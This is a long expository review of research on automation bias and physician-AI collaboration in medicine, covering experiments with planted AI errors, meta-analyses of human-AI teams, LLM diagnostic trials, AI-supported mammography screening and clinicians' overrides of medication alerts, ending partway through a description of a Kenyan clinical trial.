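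In a 2012 systematic review of automation bias in healthcare, Goddard and colleagues proposed counting negative consultations, in which a clinician has the right answer, sees wrong advice and switches to a wrong answer. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) gives the rate as 6% to 11% in the studies that Goddard and colleagues reviewed. It also cites a pooled estimate that wrong decision support makes an incorrect judgement 26% more likely. If clinicians alone would get 20 cases in 100 wrong, they would get about 25 wrong with such advice.

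The rate of negative consultations will be low wherever the software is usually right, because a consultation can only be negative if the advice was wrong and the clinician was initially right. Later experiments that examined wrong advice separately found much larger effects.

In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Each X-ray came with a short case description and a suggested diagnosis, which was right for six X-rays and wrong for two. Both groups were far more accurate when the advice was right. When it was wrong, 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other physicians gave a wrong diagnosis both times. Another 28% of the radiologists and 17% of the others rejected the wrong advice both times.

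For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists graded 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The figures were 81% and 25% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82% and 46% for very experienced ones.

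Neither experiment had clinicians read the images without advice, so the radiologists' 20% might be far below what they would have managed alone, or the mammograms might have been hard to grade anyway. Clinicians also accept wrong output about real patients. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which they accepted a quarter of the mistaken computer readings of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat.

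### Physicians trained to question a language model

Hospitals might hope to prevent this by teaching physicians that AI makes mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate an LLM's answers critically. In the summer of 2025, each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. A random half of the physicians received the model's unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had planted clinically significant errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

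According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), physicians earn points in each case for naming three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a top choice and up to three next steps. Physicians given unaltered recommendations scored 85% on average, and those whose recommendations included planted errors scored 73%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The top diagnosis was right in 90% of cases in the first group and 76% in the second.

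The 14 points are an average over all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the errors did not affect the other three, physicians lost about 28 points on each altered case. The research digest NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss was probably larger among those who read the recommendations.

The course clearly didn't make these physicians immune to wrong advice. But as *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, all of them had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped. Untrained physicians might have lost the same 14 points, or many more.

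Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object to calling the result automation bias. They argue that it shows the effect of wrong information, whatever its source. A physician who gets a wrong diagnosis from a senior colleague will probably also do worse. The term "automation bias" applies only when people give advice too much weight because it comes from a machine.

Qazi and colleagues' trial could not show whether the 14-point loss came from automation bias or simply from bad advice, because it had no control group that received identical wrong recommendations but believed they came from a human colleague. Equal losses in the two groups would have meant that physicians were simply responding to bad advice, while any extra loss in the ChatGPT group would have been automation bias. The trial also had no group without recommendations, which would have shown whether wrong advice is worse than none.

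The chest X-ray experiment did compare sources. Human experts wrote all the advice, but Gaube and colleagues told some participants that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. Radiologists rated the advice as worse when they thought it came from AI, but the label made no significant difference to the accuracy of either group's diagnoses. The objection seems right, at least for chest X-rays.

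However, that experiment varied only the label. A physician may also trust an LLM's answer because it is fluent and lists reasons, unlike a short suggestion under an X-ray. Testing this would require comparing an LLM's wrong answer with the kind a busy colleague would give.

The remedy depends on whether physicians trust machines too much or trust advice in general too much. If they overrate machines, teaching them how machines fail should help. If any ready-made answer sways them, the timing of the advice may matter more than such training. Gaube and colleagues note that physicians usually ask a colleague after looking at the case themselves, whereas software can present its answer first.

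### Wrong labels and contrary results

A written case gives the physician one chance to spot an error. Physicians who use a system for months also see how their patients fare, and could learn from those outcomes that the system is unreliable. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether physicians learn this way in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, which reports two experiments with 223 physicians and an invented disease and drug.

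In the first experiment, 105 physicians saw 60 patients one at a time. They were told that an AI system had classified 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. In fact, 70% of patients in each group recovered with the drug and 20% recovered without it, so the labels did not predict who would benefit.

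The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "high sensitivity" patients and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness from 0 to 100, giving it 70 for the first group and 51 for the second. The correct rating for both groups was 50, the difference between 70% and 20%.

The physicians' treatment choices helped hide the error. At those treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients would recover, compared with about 14 of the others, only because more of them got the drug. A physician who remembered only how many patients in each group recovered would conclude that the labels were right. The useful comparison is between the treated patients in each group, who recovered equally often.

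In the second experiment, the drug did nothing, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The 118 physicians gave it to 78% of the "high sensitivity" patients and 37% of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 68 for the first group and 47 for the second, when the correct rating was zero for both.

Vinas and colleagues concede that the physicians may have been reasonable to defer to the labels. The disease was unfamiliar, nobody had said the system was untested, and medical training encourages physicians to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. A rough calculation supports this defence for the first experiment. The average physician treated about 27 patients with one label and 17 with the other. With so few patients, the difference between the two groups' recovery rates has a margin of error of about 28 percentage points. The physicians' two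 ratings differed by less than 20 points, so the results they saw didn't rule out what the labels indicated.

The defence is weaker for the second experiment. The average physician in that experiment treated about 35 patients and left 25 untreated, which was enough to estimate the drug's effect to within about 23 points, but still rated a useless drug at 47 or higher. People also come to believe in useless treatments without AI, especially when most patients recover anyway, so only the gap between the two ratings can be attributed to the labels.

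### Errors that real systems make

Researchers invented the errors in all these experiments. Other studies have used working software and its actual mistakes, usually with an unaided reading for comparison.

Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts, most with more than 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts did this first without software, then at least two weeks later with the software's estimate on the screen. The percentage matters because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too few tumour cells. The researchers therefore counted an estimate as right if it fell on the same side of a 25% cut-off as the true value.

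In the 560 assisted readings, experts moved to the software's side of the cut-off 67 times. These changes corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 38 (7% of assisted readings), so they introduced slightly more errors than they fixed.

Yet the estimates became more accurate on average. Without a time limit, the typical error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points. The two results are compatible because experts moved about halfway from their own estimate towards the software's. Suppose the true figure is 24%, the expert first estimates 16% and the software's estimate is 36%. The expert settles on 26%, which is much closer to the truth but on the wrong side of the cut-off.

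The 7% may also include changes that had nothing to do with the software. Pathologists find this task hard, and one who estimates 24% one day may well estimate 27% two weeks later. A second unaided round would have shown how often that happens.

In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists diagnosed lung tissue with and without an AI model. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings (2.3%), and the pathologists agreed with its wrong answer in 93 of them. That count overstates automation bias, because in 81 of the 93 the unaided diagnosis had also been wrong. In the other 12, or 0.2% of all assisted readings, the model's mistake turned a right diagnosis into a wrong one.

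That is reassuring about the total harm, but less so about the pathologists' ability to catch errors. Their assisted diagnosis differed from the model's in the other 27 readings, so they were right unaided in at most 39 of the 120 (the 12 plus the 27). So they gave up at least 31% of the correct diagnoses that the model contradicted. Harm was rare mainly because the model was seldom wrong, and because its errors tended to fall on cases the pathologists also got wrong.

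Omission errors may be harder to avoid, because there is no wrong suggestion to question. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a University of Nottingham study in which 10 readers interpreted 60 mammography cases alone and, six weeks later, with a commercial tool that marks suspicious areas. In the 14 cases where the tool failed to mark the cancer, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% alone and 39% with the tool.

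The researchers also tracked the readers' eyes, which bears on Skitka's question of whether people fail to look at contrary evidence or look at it and discount it. In the cases with missed cancers, readers fixed their gaze slightly less often with the tool, 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47. If this rate is a fair guide to how closely they searched, the change seems too small to explain such a large fall in sensitivity. Many readers probably looked at the cancer and decided it wasn't one.

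In the 14 cases where the tool raised a false alarm, readers correctly cleared 21% without the tool and 39% with it, the opposite of what automation bias would predict. The tool may have made readers less willing to recall anyone for further tests, which would lead them to miss cancers but also to clear more healthy women.

In a much smaller study, *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 21 clinicians the records of four children each. For two of the four, software underlined behaviours that matched the diagnostic criteria for autism and suggested a diagnosis based on how many it found. When the suggestion was right, trainees diagnosed correctly 69% of the time and fully trained clinicians 56%. When it was wrong, trainees never diagnosed correctly, while fully trained clinicians did so 67% of the time.

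Judging from the percentages, trainees faced a wrong suggestion in only about four decisions and trained clinicians in about six. All the wrong suggestions concerned the same two children, whose records may simply have been difficult. Trained clinicians did better with wrong suggestions than with right ones, probably by chance. The study gives a reason to test trainees separately, but not a usable estimate of how often wrong suggestions mislead them.

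### When a fallible system still helps

A system that sometimes misleads clinicians may still be worth having. Suppose clinicians alone get 70% of cases right. With right advice they get 80%, and with wrong advice 30%. Right advice therefore adds 10 points and wrong advice removes 40. If the system is wrong in a share e of cases, the average change in accuracy is:

(1 − e) × 10 − e × 40

The average effect is zero when the error rate e is 10/(10 + 40), or 20%, and the system helps below that rate. At an error rate of 10%, clinicians gain 5 points on average, and at 30% they lose 5.

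The break-even error rate has the same form as the treatment threshold. It is the gain in accuracy from right advice, divided by the gap between accuracy with right advice and accuracy with wrong advice. Dratsch and colleagues measured only the gap, which was 60 points for inexperienced radiologists. If these radiologists would have graded 70% of the mammograms correctly without advice, right advice added 10 points and the break-even rate is about 16%. If they would have graded only 50% correctly, it added 30 points and the break-even rate is about 50%. Without knowing their unaided accuracy, we can't tell from this experiment whether to keep or withdraw a system that errs in a quarter of cases.

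Qazi and colleagues' trial also had no group working without an LLM. An earlier trial in Pakistan, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, did, and physicians with an LLM scored about 28 points higher than those without one. If correct advice helped as much in the later trial, a 28-point loss on an altered case would only have returned physicians to the score they would have had without ChatGPT. This is a guess, because the trials tested different physicians. However, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnostic study in which wrong AI support made health professionals less accurate than they were unaided.

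The calculation can also be done for cancers alone. Suppose a mammography tool misses 10% of cancers and readers' sensitivity for those falls by 32 points, as in Nottingham. To break even, readers' sensitivity for the other 90% would have to rise by about 3.6 points. This seems achievable, because *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* found that radiologists reading 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer, were more accurate overall with an AI system. But a tool that breaks even on average may still harm patients whose clinicians are the most easily misled.

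A hospital can't take the error rate for this calculation from most of the experiments, because the researchers chose how often the advice would be wrong. It was wrong for a quarter of the chest X-rays, 30% of the later mammograms and half of the cases in one arm of the ChatGPT trial. Researchers need many errors because each clinician sees only a few cases. By comparison, the lung pathology model erred in 2.3% of readings.

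The harm can't simply be scaled down in proportion, because the error rate can change how people behave. A physician who catches two mistakes in six cases may start to check everything, while one who has seen 200 right answers in a row may stop checking. Clinicians could therefore be more likely to follow an error in practice than in an experiment. On the other hand, a researcher can plant an error in a case that most clinicians would get right. If real errors fall mainly on hard cases, as in the lung trial, many of the clinicians who follow them would have been wrong anyway.

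The mix of patients matters too. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists read 758 screening mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. When these images were first read in ordinary screening, radiologists found 61% of the cancers and correctly cleared 98% of the other women. In the study, radiologists working without AI found 81% but cleared only 67%, presumably because they expected cancer. With AI, they found 75% and cleared 86%.

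Radiologists in the study therefore detected a net 23 fewer cancers with the AI support, but they were far more suspicious than usual. In ordinary screening, fewer than one woman in a hundred has cancer, so the software has less suspicion to reduce. The same caution applies to the Nottingham result, since 40 of its 60 cases were cancers. These experiments establish that wrong advice can mislead clinicians, but measuring how often it does requires studies of clinicians treating real patients.

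### Experience, training, time and confidence

Experience usually helps clinicians resist wrong advice. The very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment resisted wrong suggestions about twice as often as the inexperienced ones, who were especially prone to accept suggestions that overstated how suspicious an image was. Rosbach and colleagues found that more experienced pathologists moved less towards the software's estimate, though the effect was modest. *What's the Difference?* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted self-diagnosis, cites a study in which non-specialists were especially likely to accept wrong AI recommendations.

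But Gaube and colleagues found that years of experience did not significantly predict which physicians would follow wrong advice. In an experiment by Vinas and colleagues, physicians made the same mistakes that members of the public had made in an earlier version. A plausible explanation is that experience protects people when it gives them an independent way to check the advice. A senior radiologist can compare a suggested grade with thousands of remembered mammograms, but nobody has experience of an invented disease. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* similarly reports that people defer more when an output is harder to verify.

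There is less evidence about training physicians to use AI. Physicians were still vulnerable to wrong advice after the 20-hour course. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later trial, found that trained physicians did better with warning cues beside the recommendations. Neither result shows how much worse physicians would have done without training. Measuring that would require a trial that randomly assigns physicians to the course and then gives everyone the same mixture of right and wrong advice.

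The findings on time pressure conflict. Rosbach and colleagues gave experts a 10-second countdown for half of the images. There were 19 negative consultations in 280 readings both with and without the countdown. But the experts moved further towards the software's estimate when time was short, and their average error in the negative consultations rose from 19 to 28 percentage points. *What's the Difference?* describes another pathology experiment, in which software that repeated a pathologist's own mistake tended to reinforce it, but less so when the pathologist was rushed.

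Perhaps a rushed reader sometimes relies on the advice and sometimes barely absorbs it. A countdown also poorly imitates the pressure of a busy clinic, which comes from a long list of waiting cases and builds up over the day.

If clinicians felt less sure when they were about to follow an error, a hospital could send their doubtful cases to a second reader. In the chest X-ray experiment, physicians were less confident in their wrong diagnoses. In the autism study, clinicians were highly confident whether the software was right or wrong. Rosbach and colleagues found that the software they tested raised experts' confidence, and that experts who felt more confident while using it also relied on it more. This could be because confidence makes people less careful, or because agreeing with the software makes them confident.

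Clinicians' opinions of AI seem to have little bearing on whether they follow its advice. Radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment thought less of advice labelled as AI but followed it just as often as other advice. In the first experiment with the invented drug, physicians who considered the AI system unreliable were about as likely as the others to let its labels guide their treatment.

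## Does a physician with a system do better than either alone?

Suppose that a physician and a system each judge the same 100 scans for a blood clot. The system is right in 90 cases and the physician in 75, and their answers overlap like this:

| | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Physician right | 70 | 5 |
| Physician wrong | 20 | 5 |

A physician who always deferred to the system would get 90 cases right. One who always knew which to believe would get 95, because both are wrong in the remaining five. The physician and the system disagree in 25 cases, and the physician is right in only five of those. As in the broken-leg example, overriding helps only if successful overrides outnumber mistaken ones.

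Suppose the physician overrides the system in four of the five cases where only the physician was right and in eight of the 20 where only the system was right. Together they get 86 right answers, 11 more than the physician alone and four fewer than the system alone. Even a physician who settled every disagreement by tossing a coin would average 82.5. A study that only compares physicians with and without software can therefore report a large gain even when physicians using the software are less accurate than the software alone.

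The most a physician could add depends on how much their errors overlap with the system's. With the same totals of 90 and 75, the physician might be right in all ten cases that the system gets wrong, and always choosing the correct answer of the two would then give 100 correct cases. Or the physician might be right only where the system is also right, and no override could help. The two accuracy figures alone don't show which is closer to the truth. All of this arithmetic assumes that a missed clot and a false alarm are equally bad.

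### Results across many experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The combination performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone but 0.23 worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone. Standard deviations make different kinds of score comparable, and a difference of 0.2 is usually called small and 0.5 medium. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer.

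People and AI together outperformed either alone by 0.46 when people were the better of the two, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. One set of experiments in the analysis used the same design for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI again 73% and the two together 90%.

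Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. The clot example offers a simpler explanation, which may also be true. The weaker partner is wrong in most disagreements, so people who tend to stick with their own answer do well when they are the stronger partner and badly otherwise.

Most of these experiments were not about medicine, and many participants were students or online workers. Most of the experiments also involved choosing between fixed options. In tasks that involved creating something, such as text or images, the combination did slightly better than either alone, though the difference could be due to chance.

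The same researchers have since built an automated version, in which AI agents find the studies and extract the results. As of October 2026, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers on generative AI, with almost no overlap with the earlier set. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 but fell short of whichever was better, people alone or AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments tested the AI alone. The shortfall is larger than in the 2024 analysis, but the margins of error overlap, so it may not have grown. Both analyses probably make the combination look slightly worse than it is, because choosing the higher of two measured scores tends to favor the one raised by chance.

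Health care seems to follow the same pattern. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes Liu and colleagues' meta-analysis of 52 health-care studies. AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but clinicians and AI together outperformed either one alone less often than expected.

### How radiologists misweigh a probability

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, studied what goes wrong when a capable physician sees a capable system's answer. They paid 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays, sometimes with the patient's clinical history and sometimes with an AI system's probability for each finding. Five experienced chest radiologists supplied the reference answers. The AI matched these answers more closely than 78% of the participants did, and a formula combining the AI's probability with a radiologist's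 own would have done better still.

The radiologists moved their estimates towards the AI's, but on average they became no more accurate and took about 4% longer. The clinical history, however, reduced their average error by 4%. Radiologists improved when the AI gave a finding a very low probability and got worse when it gave an intermediate one, and these effects offset each other on average.

One of the two mistakes Agarwal and colleagues identify is that radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own. This mistake alone would only lose some of the AI's benefit, because a radiologist who moves too little in the right direction still ends up closer to the right answer.

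The other mistake is double-counting. The AI analyzes the same X-ray as the radiologist, so its prediction partly repeats what the radiologist has already seen. In a hypothetical example, 10% of patients have a finding, which is odds of 1 to 9. A radiologist notices a faint shadow that triples the odds to 1 to 3, or 25%. The AI detects the same shadow and nothing else, and also gives 25%. The correct probability is still 25%, but a radiologist who treats the AI's prediction as separate evidence triples the odds again and arrives at 50%.

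Double-counting can also push an estimate the wrong way. Suppose the radiologist thinks the probability is 60% and the AI gives 30%. Since 30% is well above the usual 10%, the radiologist takes it as support and raises the estimate above 60%. But if the image were that suspicious, the AI would probably have given more than 30%, so its prediction should have lowered the estimate. In the experiment, AI probabilities between 20% and 60% raised radiologists' estimates on average, when correct weighing would have lowered them.

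These findings are compatible with the experiments in which clinicians followed wrong advice. A radiologist can underuse good predictions and still abandon a correct reading because of a poor one.

Agarwal and colleagues then calculated who should read which X-rays, given how radiologists actually behaved. If missing a finding does little harm, the AI should read nearly all of them. If it does great harm, radiologists should be involved in about half of the cases, and in most of those they should not see the AI's prediction. This supports the separation of roles that Rajpurkar, a co-author, advocates. But if radiologists learned to combine the AI's prediction with their own reading correctly, many more X-rays should go to a radiologist with AI. The study also used an AI system from 2019 and judged accuracy against expert opinion, not confirmed disease.

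Experience changes how radiologists respond to a system's output. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced software that detects clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of its positive results at first and 12% by the second year. Patient mortality did not change, but overall mortality is too blunt a measure to show whether the radiologist or the software was right when they disagreed. Without knowing that, we can't tell whether rejecting fewer results was an improvement.

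### Language models and written cases

The widest gap between a model alone and physicians using it comes from a trial that prompted much of the later work. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half could use GPT-4 in addition to their usual resources. Graders scored their diagnoses, reasons and next steps, much as in the trial with planted errors. The physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

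The comparison with GPT-4 alone was slightly uneven. The researchers had refined the prompt they gave the model, while the physicians had to write their own. The model's score is also based on only 18 answers (three attempts at each case). The grading may have favored the model too, since an LLM can list findings for and against a diagnosis in seconds, while a physician has to type them out. Still, 16 points is a large gap, and every physician whose transcript was preserved had used the model.

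The same model did help with questions about how to manage a patient's care, which often have no clear right answer. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, a trial with 92 physicians, those with GPT-4 scored higher on these questions than those without it.

Several of the researchers on the diagnostic trial suspected that the problem was how physicians and the model worked together. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) instructed a GPT-4 system to analyse each case independently, compare its analysis with the clinician's, point out disagreements and comment on each diagnosis. They tested it with 70 clinicians on the same six cases. The AI's analysis was shown to 27 clinicians before they answered, while the other 43 answered first and could then revise.

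Clinicians averaged 75% with their usual resources, 85% when the AI answered before them and 82% when it answered after them. The AI alone averaged 87%, according to the paper's results section. The abstract gives 90%, but that is a rounded median and isn't directly comparable with the averages. Clinicians with AI scored slightly lower than the AI alone. The difference was not statistically significant, but the AI's score comes from only 30 answers, so the trial can't establish that they were equally good.

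The 75% is the average of the first answers from the group that saw the AI second. No group reconsidered its answers without AI, so some of the rise from 75% to 82% may come from taking another look at the case.

Whether the clinician or the AI went first made no significant difference to the overall score, but the trial was designed to detect a gap of 10 points, and the observed gap was 3. Clinicians who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9% better on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would most affect a patient. We would expect this if the AI is usually right and seeing its answer first makes clinicians more likely to follow it. When the AI is wrong, the same order could do more harm.

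Seeing the AI's analysis sometimes lowered clinicians' scores, even when they had answered first. Their scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12, nearly always by one point out of four. Nobody had planted errors in this trial, so the 12 cases give some idea of how often a fairly accurate model makes a clinician's answer worse.

The clinicians also influenced the AI. When it went second, clinicians pasted in their own answers along with the case, and the system had instructions to complete its analysis before considering them. Everett and colleagues examined 29 cases from each group. When the AI had seen the clinician's three diagnoses, 48% of its supposedly independent lists included all of them. When it had not, only 3% of its lists included all three diagnoses that a clinician in the other group had given for the same case.

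A clinician who receives such a list may take the agreement as confirmation, even though the model is largely repeating the clinician's ideas. The list is also less likely to include a disease that the clinician has overlooked. The obvious remedy is to have the model answer before it receives the clinician's diagnoses, instead of telling it to ignore them.

Practice with generative AI may explain part of the improvement since the earlier trial, although Everett and colleagues credit the new design. In their trial, 39% of clinicians already used generative AI every week, compared with 16% of physicians in the earlier one. No group in the new trial used ordinary GPT-4, so the trial did not compare the new design with it.

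### Newer models

Both diagnostic trials tested GPT-4, and the models of late 2026 are much stronger. A more recent study, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), used simulated consultations instead of written cases. Physicians included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 75% of consultations with AI assistance and 65% without it, a difference of about 12 percentage points after statistical adjustment. This is a clear gain over physicians alone, but it doesn't show whether assisted physicians did better than the AI alone.

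A better system can make physicians more accurate while leaving them fewer errors to correct. Suppose the system in the clot example improves until it is right in 97 cases, and the physician, still right in 75, catches only one of its three errors. They now disagree in 24 cases, and the physician is right in one of them. Even if the physician always chose correctly between the two answers, that would add only one correct answer to the system's 97. Trials of older systems may therefore underestimate both how well physicians do with AI and how selective they need to be about overriding it.

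### Letting software allocate the reading

In the trials discussed so far, a physician saw a system's answer and then made the decision. The MASAI trial in Sweden used software mainly to decide how many radiologists should read each mammogram. Two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram there. In the trial's AI group, software gave each examination a risk score and sent the lower-risk ones to one radiologist and the higher-risk ones to two. It also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

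The trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to this arrangement or to standard double reading. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results, including interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next round. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports the detection and workload figures, which come from an earlier analysis of the trial.

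| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Reading workload | 44% lower | – |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, a difference that could be due to chance. The trial aimed to show that AI support did not raise the rate by more than 20%. It narrowly succeeded, since the data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise.

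The increase in detection is more certain, but its value is harder to judge. AI-supported reading found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women and was followed by only 0.2 fewer interval cancers. Some of the remaining 1.2 would probably have been found at the next screening, and finding them earlier may help. Others might never have caused trouble, and finding those exposes women to needless treatment. They would still raise measured sensitivity, because they count as cancers detected by screening. None of the trial's analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

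MASAI is the strongest evidence that physicians using software can do better, with less work, than physicians alone. It doesn't show whether they do better than the software alone, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram. The meta-analyses offer some support for dividing up the work. In the 2026 analysis, combinations of people and AI performed better when each handled different parts of a task, though this finding was exploratory. The 2024 analysis found only three experiments that had assigned the parts in advance.

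### Where the physician still adds something

In the chest X-ray experiment, radiologists alone did better than the AI alone when its prediction was uncertain. This advantage is useful because the software's predicted probability shows which cases to send to a radiologist. Radiologists also benefited from the clinical history, but that advantage will last only until software can read it too.

Physicians also gather the information that software needs. Clinicians had selected and summarised the findings in the written cases, so neither the physicians nor GPT-4 had to decide what to ask or examine. Goh and colleagues warn against concluding from their results that an LLM should diagnose without a physician's oversight. Their trial can't show how well the model would do with a patient who mentions the important symptom last or not at all.

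In colonoscopy, the physician steers the camera and removes growths while software marks possible ones on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial with 685 patients in which this support raised the share of patients with at least one detected adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, from 40.4% to 54.8%. In another trial, with 1,058 patients, the share rose from 20.3% to 29.1%. The first trial's gain was mainly in small adenomas, and neither trial measured whether fewer patients developed cancer. There is no software-only result for comparison because the software can't perform the examination.

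For tasks that software can do alone, developers could try to make its errors differ from the physician's. Everett and colleagues cite 2020 work by Wilder and colleagues, who trained a model to find breast cancer in lymph nodes. They made it most accurate where pathologists are weakest, and it learned when to refer a case to a pathologist. The most accurate system may not be the one that helps a physician most. If a system is right in only 88 of the 100 clot cases, but all 12 of its errors fall where the physician is right, the two together could get every case right. That would still require a reliable way to tell which is right when they disagree.

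## What clinicians do with advice in working clinics

In the experiments with planted errors, clinicians often followed advice they should have rejected. Hospital records of medication alerts suggest the opposite problem, because physicians dismiss most of the alerts they see. Older studies found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of them, and recent figures are often near the top of that range. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) reports that physicians at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, overrode 6,551 of 7,098 drug-interaction alerts for inpatients in 2020, or 92%.

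An override in these counts means only that the physician went ahead with the order. The two most common reasons physicians gave in Medina were that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33%) or adjust the dose as recommended (27%). If they did so, about 60% of the overrides followed the alert's advice, and physicians rejected the advice outright in at most 37% of all alerts. But entering a reason to get past an alert doesn't prove that the physician followed through, for example by ordering a blood test.

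### How alerts lose their effect

*Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts* lists several causes of high override rates, including alerts with little clinical relevance, poor visual design and inconsistent drug databases. The resulting loss of trust is usually called alert fatigue. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* adds that overriding can become a habit, so that clinicians also dismiss alerts that could prevent harm. It also cites reductions in medication errors of up to 81% in hospitals with decision support, so switching the alerts off isn't obviously better.

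The Epic Sepsis Model shows how clinicians can get into the habit of ignoring alerts. Hundreds of US hospitals used it before any independent evaluation. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a later evaluation covering 38,455 hospital stays. The model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and its positive predictive value was 12%, so a clinician who ignored every alert would have been right 88% of the time.

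Ignoring these alerts could still be a mistake. By the threshold formula, checking a patient with a 12% chance of sepsis is worthwhile if the benefit of catching one case outweighs the burden of about seven unnecessary checks, and it probably does. But clinicians experience the unnecessary checks directly and may never learn which dismissed alert was for a patient who had sepsis.

Physicians respond differently to an alert that appears only for patients at particular risk. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers a warning about common painkillers for patients whose genes make them break these drugs down slowly. From 2020 to 2024, physicians overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts, or 37%. The override rate ranged from 4% in emergency medicine to 57% in rheumatology.

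Nearly all of these overrides (845 of 882) were for patients whose records showed earlier use of such a painkiller. Physicians overrode 60% of the alerts for those patients and only 4% of the rest. They apparently took earlier use as a sign that the patient tolerates the drug. That is reasonable up to a point, but a week without problems is weak evidence that a patient can safely take the drug for months.

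### A language model in Kenyan clinics

Most medication alerts apply fixed rules, but Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has tried an LLM. In the first version of its tool, AI Consult, clinicians had to click a button to get the model's comments on a case. Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, found that clinicians clicked it in 22% of 258,106 visits between February and October 2024, with use rising from 4% to 47% over that period. The researchers suspected that overconfidence limited use, since a clinician who feels sure of a diagnosis has little reason to click.

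The second version, introduced in January 2025, runs without a click. GPT-4o reads the notes as the clinician moves from one field of the record to the next, and the screen shows green for no concerns, yellow for minor ones and red for serious ones. A red alert opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of this version at 16 Penda clinics. Researchers assigned 103 clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care, to work with or without the tool. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and telephoned them 3 and 14 days after the visit. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered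 harm such as a missed diagnosis. Family physicians judged each case without knowing which group the patient was in.

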